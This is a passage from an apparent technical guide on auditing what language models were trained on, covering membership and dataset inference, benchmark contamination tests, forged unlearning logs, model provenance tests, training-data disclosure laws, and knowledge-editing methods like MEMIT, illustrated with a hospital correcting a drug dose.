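A test also needs a known false-positive rate, the share of texts outside the training data that it flags. Suppose a test flags 3.8% of the texts in the training data and 1% of those outside it. If 200 of 100,000 candidate texts were in the training data, the test will flag about 8 of them and 998 others, so more than 99% of its flags will be wrong. If half of the candidates were in the training data, 79% of its flags will be right.

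### How much one document reveals

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports those two rates from an unusually well-controlled experiment. It used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data and the order in which the model saw it. The researchers repeated the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining with a few documents swapped in. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, a coin flip decided which one went in. The institute's own run was the reference because it differed only in the swapped documents.

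The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. One appearance made each token about 2.2% more likely on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. A random inserted document scored higher than a random unused one 77% of the time (an AUROC of 0.767). But the gains varied so much between documents that the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the share caught to 8.8%.

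Some types of text are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type, the test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repeated texts are also easier to detect. The test caught 14% of papers that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although each rate is based on only about 100 pairs. A leaflet copied onto many pharmacy websites would therefore be easier to detect than one that appeared once.

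The trace of a document fades as training continues. Documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect, but they were still about as detectable at the end as later ones because the model was learning in larger steps when it was trained on them. Turning the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect, so deployers of chat models may still be able to test for a document, although the AUROC fell to 0.697.

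An outsider wouldn't have the identical run that made these results possible. Without any reference model, the best test had an AUROC of 0.566, where 0.5 is guessing. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found no test with an AUROC significantly above 0.5 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It compared text the models had already seen with text from later in the same training run, so the two groups differed only by chance.

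In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether using more reference models would improve membership inference. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each attack they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same pool of text, so they could measure how each text normally scored on models that had been trained on it and on models that hadn't.

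When models saw the data only once, as is common in pretraining, the highest AUROC was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553. Training a smaller model on two passes through half as much text raised its AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744. Banaei and colleagues got a higher AUROC for a model of about a billion parameters, probably because their reference was nearly identical to the target and their documents came late in training. Nobody has run experiments like these on the largest commercial models, and Hayes and colleagues found no steady trend with size that would support extrapolating to them.

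### The missing counterpart

Earlier papers reported much better results, with AUROCs around 0.8. Many of them treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as training data and newer texts as unused. The two groups also differ in topic and style, so a program can use those differences to sort the texts without access to the model. For example, an article about a 2023 balloon incident can't have been in a dataset from 2017. Such programs beat the best published attacks on several of these tests. In 2024, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* found that most attacks barely beat guessing once the two groups were properly comparable.

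Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better comparison texts won't solve the problem. The false-positive rate of an accusation is the chance that a model trained without the text would look just as suspicious. To measure it, an outsider would have to train such models, which requires the rest of the training data and a great deal of money.

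Testing the released model on other texts doesn't measure the false-positive rate for a particular text, which is how often models trained without that text would be wrongly flagged. Suppose half of all models trained without a hospital's leaflet would, by chance, have a suspiciously low loss on it. The false-positive rate for that leaflet would be 50%, yet the hospital could test its one model on thousands of other unseen leaflets and get no false alarms.

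Some researchers propose comparing a published text with the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but none of the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter". For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book doesn't show that the developer trained it on the book, though some authors have offered this ability as evidence in court.

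Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof:

- A canary is a random string that the owner adds to a text before publishing it, such as a nine-digit number hidden in a web page. The owner later ranks the real number by loss among alternatives that could equally well have been chosen. If the model never saw the number, the chance that it ranks in the top $k$ of $N$ is at most $k/N$, so a place in the top 10 of 1,000 has a false-positive rate of at most 1%.
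- A watermark is a slight preference for certain words, selected with a secret random key, that runs through the whole text. A model trained on enough watermarked text shows the same preference.
- In extraction, the model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage from a prompt that doesn't contain it.

The first two work only for owners who prepared before publication, so they can't help the hospital with an old leaflet. Extraction might help, but if the model recited the leaflet, it could have learned the text from a copy on any website. The leaflet could also have been in the training data even if the model didn't recite it.

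### Evidence from a whole collection

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts to test whether a developer trained a model on a collection, such as a newspaper's archive. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), the claimant supplies the suspect texts and a second set that the developer could not have seen. A simple model learns from half of each set how to combine several membership scores into one. A statistical test then checks whether the remaining suspect texts score higher than the remaining unseen ones.

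If $d$ is the average difference within a pair of texts divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-positive rate is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

For the OLMo documents, $d$ was 0.71, so 13 pairs are enough. The number depends on the reference model.

| Reference model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
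|---|---|---|
| Identical run without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Retrained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Published checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |

An outsider might have the published checkpoint. Retraining the model requires its data.

These numbers also hold only if the unseen texts closely resemble the suspect ones. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on thousands of scientific papers also lowered its loss on papers it had never seen, by an average of 0.042 per token. Including a paper itself in the training data lowered the loss on it by only another 0.023. When the team compared 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, and using more papers would only increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

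*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences between blog posts caused many false positives, and warned that authors could deliberately submit dissimilar texts to falsely accuse a developer. Its remedy is to use proxy data. A second model learns to write continuations in the style of the suspect texts, and these continuations serve as the unseen set.

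This remedy needs a lot of text. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) trained the second model on 2,000 samples per dataset, about as much as a typical benchmark contains. Its output was easy to tell from real text, and the test gave the right answer in 12 of 32 cases. When they trained the second model on nearly the full datasets, the test was right in 23.

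Zarzecki and colleagues tested three methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. Ordinary dataset inference worked well when the unseen texts matched the texts being checked. But it wrongly indicated that three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on questions from two public benchmarks, probably because the benchmarks' training and test questions differ in style or difficulty. It also failed to detect the training questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in any of the seven medical models tested. Because Google's Gemma 3 gave weaker signals than other models on a certain set of mathematics questions, Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't train on them, but these misses weaken that conclusion.

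### Benchmarks in their published order

The questions in a benchmark, unlike the sentences in most texts, can usually be put in any order. There is therefore no reason for a model to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, unless it was trained on the file and partly memorised it. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test with a known false-positive rate. The test requires the model's probabilities, but not its weights or a reference model.

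The tester joins the questions into one long text, measures its probability, and repeats this for $m$ random orders. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled orders that score at least as high}}{m + 1}$$

With 100 shuffles, $p$ can't fall below about 0.01. A faster version divides the questions into, say, 50 groups, compares each group's published order with the average of its shuffled orders, and tests whether the differences are positive overall. It can produce much smaller p-values with fewer shuffles.

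Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their detection test found all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became fairly reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues also tested public models on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. With nearly 40 tests, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck is about 4%, and they treat the result as borderline.

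The test assumes that the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues had to drop 14 of the files in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, because models that couldn't have trained on them also seemed to prefer the published order. A developer can also avoid detection by shuffling or rephrasing the questions. Reasoning models are even harder to check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that even brief reinforcement learning weakened the signals that most detectors use. For someone choosing a model, a private test with new questions is more useful than any of these methods, because it measures ability whether or not the old questions leaked.

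### Filtered and deleted data

Developers sometimes say that they filtered out certain material, such as pirated books or instructions for making weapons. If a model recites a page of such a book, some copy of that page got through the filter. Knowledge of the subject is much weaker evidence that the filter failed, because the model could have learned it from reviews, news reports or textbooks. If the model recites nothing, the material may still have been in the training data.

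Whoever holds the training data can search it directly. To make sure their test documents were new to OLMo, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes (about nine trillion bytes) of its training data for matching passages of 40 words or more. They found and removed 156 overlapping documents. An assessor embedded with a developer could do the same if the developer allowed it. This search would still miss a close paraphrase.

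When people ask a company to erase their personal data, the company may say that it has removed the data's influence from its model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither the final weights nor a training log can prove this claim.

The argument rests on how training works. At each step, the developer takes a batch of $b$ examples, averages their gradients, and changes the weights by

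$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(x_i; w_t)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Only the average affects the weights, and different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose someone asks a company to delete the example $x^*$. The company goes through its log, finds each batch that contains $x^*$, and looks for a batch without it that would have produced nearly the same step. It then rewrites the log with the substitutes. The log now describes a plausible way to reach exactly the same weights without $x^*$, and the company hasn't changed the model at all.

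Thudi and colleagues call this forging. Larger batches make it easier because each example counts for less, so the averages of different batches are more alike. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, they tried random batches of 1,000 images and kept the one that gave the closest match. The resulting weights were within about $10^{-6}$ of the recorded ones. An inspector who recalculates the steps has to tolerate some mismatch, since the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

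Later papers disagree about how serious the threat is in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that an inspector can detect existing forgeries because their gradients don't match the originals closely enough. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculated that data capable of forging a given step are rare, but the calculation covers only forgeries that replace a single step. Neither result helps an outsider who has only the final weights, because recalculating any step requires the log and the data.

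Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it followed a particular procedure. To do that, it would need a cryptographic proof of which data went into each calculation. Something would also have to limit its choice of data, since it could correctly carry out a calculation on a forged batch. For example, a public random number could fix the batches in advance so that the company couldn't pick convenient ones. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The system also includes defences against two known kinds of forging. The company has to produce such proofs as it trains, so they can't be added to a model that somebody has already downloaded.

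This limit also applies to retrain equivalence. An outsider can still check whether a model behaves as if it had forgotten something, which is a separate question from whether the company retrained it.

### Whether one model derives from another

Claims about a model's parentage are much easier to check, provided both sets of weights are available. Parentage is also relevant to training data, because a fine-tuned model inherits whatever its base model learned. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, and nobody verifies the parents listed for the rest.

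*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether one model derives from another. It uses the order of the hidden units in a layer, which has no effect on the model's behaviour. Random numbers at the start of training determine which unit has which role, and fine-tuning doesn't normally change the order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The pairing is random if the models are unrelated, but if one derives from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on. With only ten units, a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 3.6 million times, and real layers have thousands of units.

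The test gives exact p-values whatever data the models trained on. Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture, it identified all 69 related pairs, even when one model had trained on an additional 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' second test first realigns the units, and it also works when the models' architectures differ. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build a smaller model. Its results behave like p-values but lack the mathematical guarantee. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a faster test whose score stays the same under such disguises.

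These tests trace weights, so they can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent. A company could therefore truthfully say that it trained its model from scratch even if the training data came largely from a competitor's chatbot.

Outsiders who can only send queries get weaker evidence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models give the same outputs more often than unrelated control models do. But models with similar training data can also give the same outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares the words that models favour on 250 factual prompts, warns that outputs can't reliably show exactly which model another was derived from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers an exact test from queries, based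 on the order of the original model's training examples. Normally only the original developer knows that order, although it could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### What the law makes developers publish

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. One is the EU's AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025 and gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Under the Act, developers must fill in a European Commission template that covers every stage of training. They must name the main public datasets, give the broad size of the data, state whether they used licensed material, user data or synthetic text, and describe how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. For scraped text, large developers must list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken.

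California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The law doesn't require a list of domains.

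Neither law requires developers to release the data or list individual documents. If a small manufacturer's website hosted the leaflet, the site would probably fall outside the top 10%, so its absence from the list wouldn't show that the leaflet was left out of the training data. If the site did appear, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the developer had collected that page and kept it after filtering. Developers also write the summaries themselves, and outsiders can check them only with the methods above.

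## Correcting individual facts

A hospital whose model gives a dangerous drug dose can correct it without finding out whether a faulty leaflet was in the training data. Anyone with the weights can use a locate-then-edit method, which finds the layers that supply a fact and recalculates some of their weights. ROME (2022) edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit (2024) adds a constraint meant to protect the model's other knowledge.

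These methods need very little proxy data, and they nearly always succeed on the usual tests. But an edited model may give contradictory answers when a question is asked in a different form, and a long series of edits can ruin the model.

### How an edit works

Suppose the model completes "The maximum daily dose of this drug is" with "40 mg", but the right answer is "4 mg". Each layer of the model contains a small network with two weight matrices. Locate-then-edit methods treat the second matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. Its input vector is the key, and its output vector is the value. At the last token of the drug's name, the key identifies the drug and the value carries facts about it to later layers.

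MEMIT makes the correction in four steps:

1. The user chooses which layers to edit. Meng and colleagues measured how much each layer's activations at a subject's name contribute to the right answer. For GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, they chose layers 3 to 8.
2. The user runs the drug's name through the model after several random openings and averages the vectors that enter $W$. This average is the drug's key.
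3. Gradient descent finds a change to the activation at the drug's name that makes "4 mg" as likely as possible.
4. MEMIT divides this change among the chosen layers and recalculates $W$ in each, from the lowest up.

The last step has to add the new fact without disturbing the old ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix $\hat W$ with the smallest total error on both:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat W k_i - m_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u} \lVert \hat W k_i - m_i \rVert^2$$

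Here $k_i$ is a key and $m_i$ is the value it should produce. The first sum covers the $n$ associations already in the layer, and the second covers the $u$ new ones. The solution is $\hat W = W + \Delta$, with

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = K_0 K_0^\top$$

The columns of $K_0$ are the old keys, and those of $K_1$ are the new ones. $R$ holds the difference between each new value and what the layer produces now. The old values don't appear, because MEMIT assumes that pretraining left $W$ as the best fit to them. The method therefore needs only $C_0$ to account for the model's existing knowledge.

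### Where proxy data comes in

$C_0$ records which directions the layer's keys normally use. Outsiders can't list the keys that the layer stored in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ from a sample of text:

$$C_0 = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[k k^\top\right]$$

The number $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how strongly the edit protects old knowledge. The sample is usually Wikipedia.

A small example shows what $C_0$ does. ROME writes the whole correction at the drug's key $k$. The share that spills over to any other key $k'$ is

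$$\frac{k^\top C_0^{-1} k'}{k^\top C_0^{-1} k}$$

For example, if keys had only two numbers and ordinary text used the first direction heavily, $C_0$ could have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the drug's key is $(1, 1)$, the spillover onto an unrelated key $(1, 0)$ is $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%. If the sample text had left out the text that uses the first direction, both diagonal entries might be 1, and the spillover would be 50%. The drug's answer would change by the same amount in both cases, so testing the corrected dose wouldn't reveal that the sample was poor.

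AlphaEdit uses $C_0$ more strictly, allowing changes only in directions that the sample text doesn't use. In theory, this leaves every old association intact, but text uses every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit treats any direction whose use falls below a threshold as unused. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) found that the resulting small errors add up. Across 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit often disturbed old associations more than MEMIT did.

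### How much text an edit needs

MEMIT's formula works only if the matrix in brackets has an inverse. Each key adds at most one direction to the matrix, and each GPT-J key has 16,384 numbers, so the matrix needs at least 16,384 independent keys. Every token of sample text supplies one key per layer. The original MEMIT used about 44 million tokens, and processing them for GPT-J took 36 hours on one graphics processor.

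Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, looked for a smaller sample that would work as well. They recommend ten times the minimum, or about 164,000 tokens for GPT-J, which is roughly the length of a long novel and 0.37% of the original amount.

The table shows results for MEMIT on GPT-J. The edits come from CounterFact, a benchmark of false statements to which a model is likely to assign low probability before editing. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

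| Tokens of sample text | Success, single edits | Success on paraphrases, single edits | Similar facts unchanged, single edits | Success, 1,024 edits at once | Similar facts unchanged, 1,024 edits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (the minimum) | 51.3% | 49.8% | 50.1% | 76.4% | 56.4% |
| 32,768 (twice) | 100% | 96.9% | 67.8% | 99.7% | 74.1% |
| 163,840 (ten times) | 100% | 95.7% | 74.9% | 99.7% | 76.1% |
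| 44 million | 100% | 94.8% | 80.3% | 99.7% | 75.7% |

With the smallest sample for which the inverse exists, single edits succeeded only about half the time. Some directions hardly appear in a sample that small, so almost nothing limits how far an edit can push in them. Doubling the sample restored the success rate. For 1,024 edits at once, ten times the minimum worked as well as the full sample.

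Single edits still improved with more text, because more of the similar facts stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues report a lower overall score for the full sample (86.3) than for the tenfold sample (88.7), but the overall score is meant to be the harmonic mean of the three single-edit columns, which is 90.9 for the full sample.

Llama 2 7B needed a larger margin. At twice the minimum, 72.5% of single MEMIT edits succeeded, compared with 98.7% at ten times the minimum. For small batches, the matrix sometimes had no inverse, apparently because many keys were nearly alike, so the team had to add a small correction term.

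Gupta and colleagues didn't test sequential edits, where corrections arrive over time, or measure whether the smaller sample harmed the model's other abilities. Their test of similar facts covers only a small part of what $C_0$ is supposed to protect. The hospital has no reason to stop at 164,000 tokens, since processing a million would take under an hour at the speed of the original calculation.

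### Edits made in one language

English Wikipedia is a natural sample for estimating $C_0$, but the hospital's doctors also ask questions in Portuguese. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether English edits carry over to other languages. They estimated $C_0$ from about 400,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, which is 28 times the minimum for Llama 3.1 8B. They then edited facts in English and asked about them in five languages.

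After edits with AlphaEdit on the CounterFact dataset, the model preferred the new answer in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. AlphaEdit gives the clearest comparison between languages because the other methods did badly even in English, where ROME succeeded in 51% of cases and MEMIT in 5%.

A correction made in English only partly reaches questions in other languages, partly because the same subject has a different key in each language. For ROME, the spillover formula gives the share that carries over as 21% in German, 9% in Chinese, 2.5% in Hindi and 1.5% in Urdu. These shares would change if $C_0$, which appears in the formula, were computed from different sample text.

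But the correction also points the wrong way. Verma and colleagues compared the change in value that a Hindi question needs with the change that the English edit supplies. The part of the needed change at right angles to the English change was about four times as long as the part along it. No choice of $C_0$ can supply the missing part, because in ROME $C_0$ affects only the size of the change the edit makes in another language, not its direction.

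An experiment supports this explanation. Training the model to represent the same fact similarly in different languages raised the share reaching Hindi questions from 2.5% to 62%. However, the success rate barely changed in Hindi, from 49.6% to 50.2%, and fell in German from 73% to 61%.

A correction works better when it is made in the language of the question. On average, a ROME edit in Hindi roughly doubled the odds of the new answer over the old one for questions in Hindi, while an English edit left those odds almost unchanged. For the Hindi edits, Verma and colleagues estimated $C_0$ from a machine translation of the same Wikipedia articles, so outsiders can make suitable proxy data this way for languages in which they have little text. They didn't test Portuguese. The hospital should make and test the correction in both of its languages.

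### Questions that an edit doesn't reach

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an edited model learns the new fact or only learns to produce certain words after a name. They tested nine methods, applying 2,000 edits from each of four datasets in batches of 100. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also gave "English" when the sentence ended in "is not".

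In another test, the team asked the edited model whether the new statement was true or false. The table shows the results for MEMIT. The team required the model to give the exact new answer, which is stricter than comparing two probabilities.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B gives the new answer | Llama 3 8B gives it after "not" | Qwen2.5 7B gives the new answer | Qwen2.5 7B judges the new statement true |
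|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 93.4% | 37.3% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% | 48.8% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 14.9% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 58.0% | 13.6% |

Editing may not cause all the failures with "not", because unedited models can also give their original answer despite a negation. A fair comparison would measure how often they do this. On Wiki-Counterfact, however, "not" nearly always stopped the edited model from giving the new answer.

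On true-or-false questions, Qwen did worse than guessing on all four datasets. The right answer was always "true", so guessing would have been right half the time. On three of the datasets, Qwen usually completed the sentence with the new answer but then rejected the same statement when asked to judge it. A doctor may well ask "Is 40 mg a safe dose?" instead of "What is the maximum dose?", and the edit might not affect the answer.

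Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit ties the new answer to the subject's name regardless of the words between them. When they used MEMIT to teach Llama facts like "Darrieux's mother tongue is not English", the model answered "English", or the equivalent for other facts, in 81.5% of cases on Multi-CounterFact. Their explanation is plausible because MEMIT computes a key at the subject's name, and these models process text from left to right, so the key can't depend on anything that comes after the name, including a "not".

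Rewording a fact can change the edit it needs, even when the meaning stays the same. For 21 facts, Verma and colleagues compared a paraphrase with a reversed version, such as "Y is the capital of X" for "The capital of X is Y". The change in value needed for the reversed version was less like the original edit than the change needed for the paraphrase.

### Damage after many edits

Many deployed models answer partly from documents that a search system retrieves, so they have to judge which documents to believe. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether 1,000 edits affect this judgement on facts that nobody edited. The main test used 174 facts that Qwen2.5 7B had known with confidence. For each, Anand wrote passages that agreed with the model or contradicted it, and measured

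$$M = \ln P(\text{alternative answer}) - \ln P(\text{remembered answer})$$

before and after the edits. A model with good judgement should have strongly positive or negative scores in clear cases and scores near zero in doubtful ones.

The clearest result came from a cautious form of LoRA, which fine-tuned the model on one fact at a time. After 1,000 edits, the model's score on the MMLU exam questions stayed at 0.6275, but the spread of $M$ on passages with false claims had shrunk by 36%. The error rate among the model's most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect. MEMIT harmed the model's judgement about as much as LoRA did, and lowered its MMLU score slightly, to 0.6050.

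General damage doesn't seem to explain the loss. Anand added increasingly strong noise to the weights until MMLU fell to 0.3725, and the model's confidence was still a better guide to its errors than after the MEMIT edits. However, the LoRA run did some harm, since it tripled the model's perplexity from 9.8 to 29.0. The unchanged MMLU score is also less precise than it looks, because all of Anand's scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test of only 400 questions.

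The edits also made the model's complete answers less accurate. Anand built a search system that returned a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for every question. The model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly before editing, 47.1% after the LoRA edits and 45.4% after the MEMIT edits. Real searches seldom return such a difficult mixture, but a hospital's search results could come close if its files held several editions of a leaflet.

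Editing left some models useless. Anand tested five combinations of model and method, and after 1,000 edits three of them scored about 0.25 on MMLU, which is what guessing would give. They were AlphaEdit on Qwen (0.2750), MEMIT on Mistral 7B (0.2425) and a more aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral (0.2125). Yet edit success was still 1.00, and results on the usual test of similar facts were not alarming. A success test that compares the probabilities of two answers can't detect this damage, because a ruined model can still give the edited answer the higher probability.

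These results don't establish a safe number of edits. When Anand gave AlphaEdit the same 1,000 facts in two other orders, Qwen scored 0.2450 and 0.5175, and with batches of 200 it scored 0.5750. Anand also estimated $C_0$ from a fifth of the usual number of samples, which may have made MEMIT and AlphaEdit more harmful. The method and the number of edits are poor guides to an edited model's condition, so the user has to test each one.

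### Methods that last longer

Newer methods can make many more edits before the model collapses. The original MEMIT calculates each new edit without accounting for earlier ones. Later versions add the keys of past edits to $C_0$, so each new edit protects both the past edits and the sample text. BetaEdit does this and also penalises the small errors that AlphaEdit allows.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, applied one at a time, 73% of those made with BetaEdit still held. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the figure was 0%, even though both included protection for past edits. The model edited with BetaEdit scored 57.4 on MMLU, slightly below its score of 59.0 after 5,000 edits. But its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2%.

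Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, started from the observation that 10,000 edits do far less harm when a method makes them all at once. They derived a way to make edits one by one and end up with the same weights. After $j$ edits, the total change is

$$\Delta_j = \Big(\sum_{i \le j} r_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(C_0 + \sum_{i \le j} k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

where $r_i$ is the gap between the value that edit $i$ requires and what the original weights produce. Measuring every gap against the original weights keeps the side effects of one edit out of the next. Under the paper's assumptions, the total change stays below a fixed limit however many edits follow. With a method that ignores past edits, it can grow in proportion to their number.

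Of 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3 8B, 91.3% succeeded. The model's MMLU score was 72.5 after the first thousand edits and 70.5 after all 10,000. It gave the new answer to only 49.0% of paraphrased questions, which a hospital would find unacceptable for a drug dose.

These results require the user to keep the original weights. The exact match with simultaneous editing holds only for edits to a single layer, or to several layers that the method treats independently. Rounding errors can also build up over thousands of steps.

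A more restrictive condition is that each edit should concern a different subject. Two facts about one drug, such as its dose and its interactions, have the same key but need different values. MEMIT's least-squares formula then fits the average of the two values, which may express neither fact. Attaching the edit to the last word of the question doesn't solve this, because many questions end in the same word. When Liu, Liu and Li tried it on Llama 3, only 54.7% of edits held after 300 edits, and the model was useless by 2,000.

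Success rates and MMLU scores also can't show whether the newer methods avoid the loss of judgement that Anand found. Anyone who wants to use these methods alongside retrieved documents would have to test for that loss separately.

### When to edit and when to keep an edit

The hospital can avoid the risk of editing the weights by putting the right dose in the prompt or in a document that the model retrieves. This also works for a deployer who has no access to the weights. The prompt has room for a handful of corrections, but a full list of drugs and doses belongs in a searchable document, which staff can update in minutes and doctors can check.

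The model's answers may still contradict the documents it is given. Even the unedited Qwen gave wrong answers about 41% of the time when Anand's documents disagreed, so the hospital should remove outdated leaflets from its collection instead of relying on the model to recognise them.

Editing makes more sense when the correction has to be in the weights themselves, for example if the hospital gives its model to clinics that run it offline with their own prompts. Editing is best suited to a few stable facts about different subjects. An edit changes particular answers, so it doesn't remove a whole subject from the model.

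The hospital should keep an unedited copy of the model and decide before editing which results would lead it to restore that copy. It should ask the model for the dose in ordinary questions and score the written answer, because a model can give "4 mg" a higher probability than "40 mg" and still write "400 mg". The questions should include paraphrases, negations and true-or-false questions about both doses, in every language the doctors use.

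Other questions should cover the same drug's interactions and side effects, as well as similar drugs. Comparing the answers to each question before and after the edit would show what else changed. A general exam after each batch of edits would catch a collapse in the model's overall performance. If the model uses retrieved documents, the hospital should also give it conflicting leaflets about drugs whose facts haven't been edited.

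Some failures should rule out an edit even if its average score is high. If a doctor asks whether 40 mg is safe and the edited model still answers yes, the hospital should restore the original weights and supply the correct dose in the prompt.

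## Removing a body of knowledge

Suppose the hospital gives its model to clinics that run it offline, where no outside filter can check the questions. The model contains some knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous in a laboratory. The hospital wants to remove that knowledge but keep everything the clinics need for treating infections. The subject has too many connected facts to edit one by one, so the hospital needs unlearning, which retrains the model on texts that represent the whole subject.

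Outsiders who have a model's weights can remove a body of knowledge from it without the original training data. Afterwards, the model often does badly on tests of that subject. However, it often loses some related knowledge too, and the removed knowledge tends to come back after a little further training.

### The forget set and the retain set

Most unlearning methods minimise the sum of two losses:

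$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

$F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set, and $\lambda$ controls how much retaining matters compared with forgetting. An outsider can use proxy data for both sets. The best-known methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Its forget loss is $\ln p_\theta(x)$, so every step makes the forget texts less likely. This loss has no minimum, because a probability can always get closer to zero. If training continues for long, the model loses the ability to write anything sensible.

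Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. If $r$ is the probability the model now gives a text divided by the probability the original model gave it, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

The method's gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its original probability. This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to about 0.02 for a text that has become 100 times less likely, so the method almost stops lowering that text's probability.

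Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations instead of probabilities. The user picks a layer and a random direction $u$, and trains the model with

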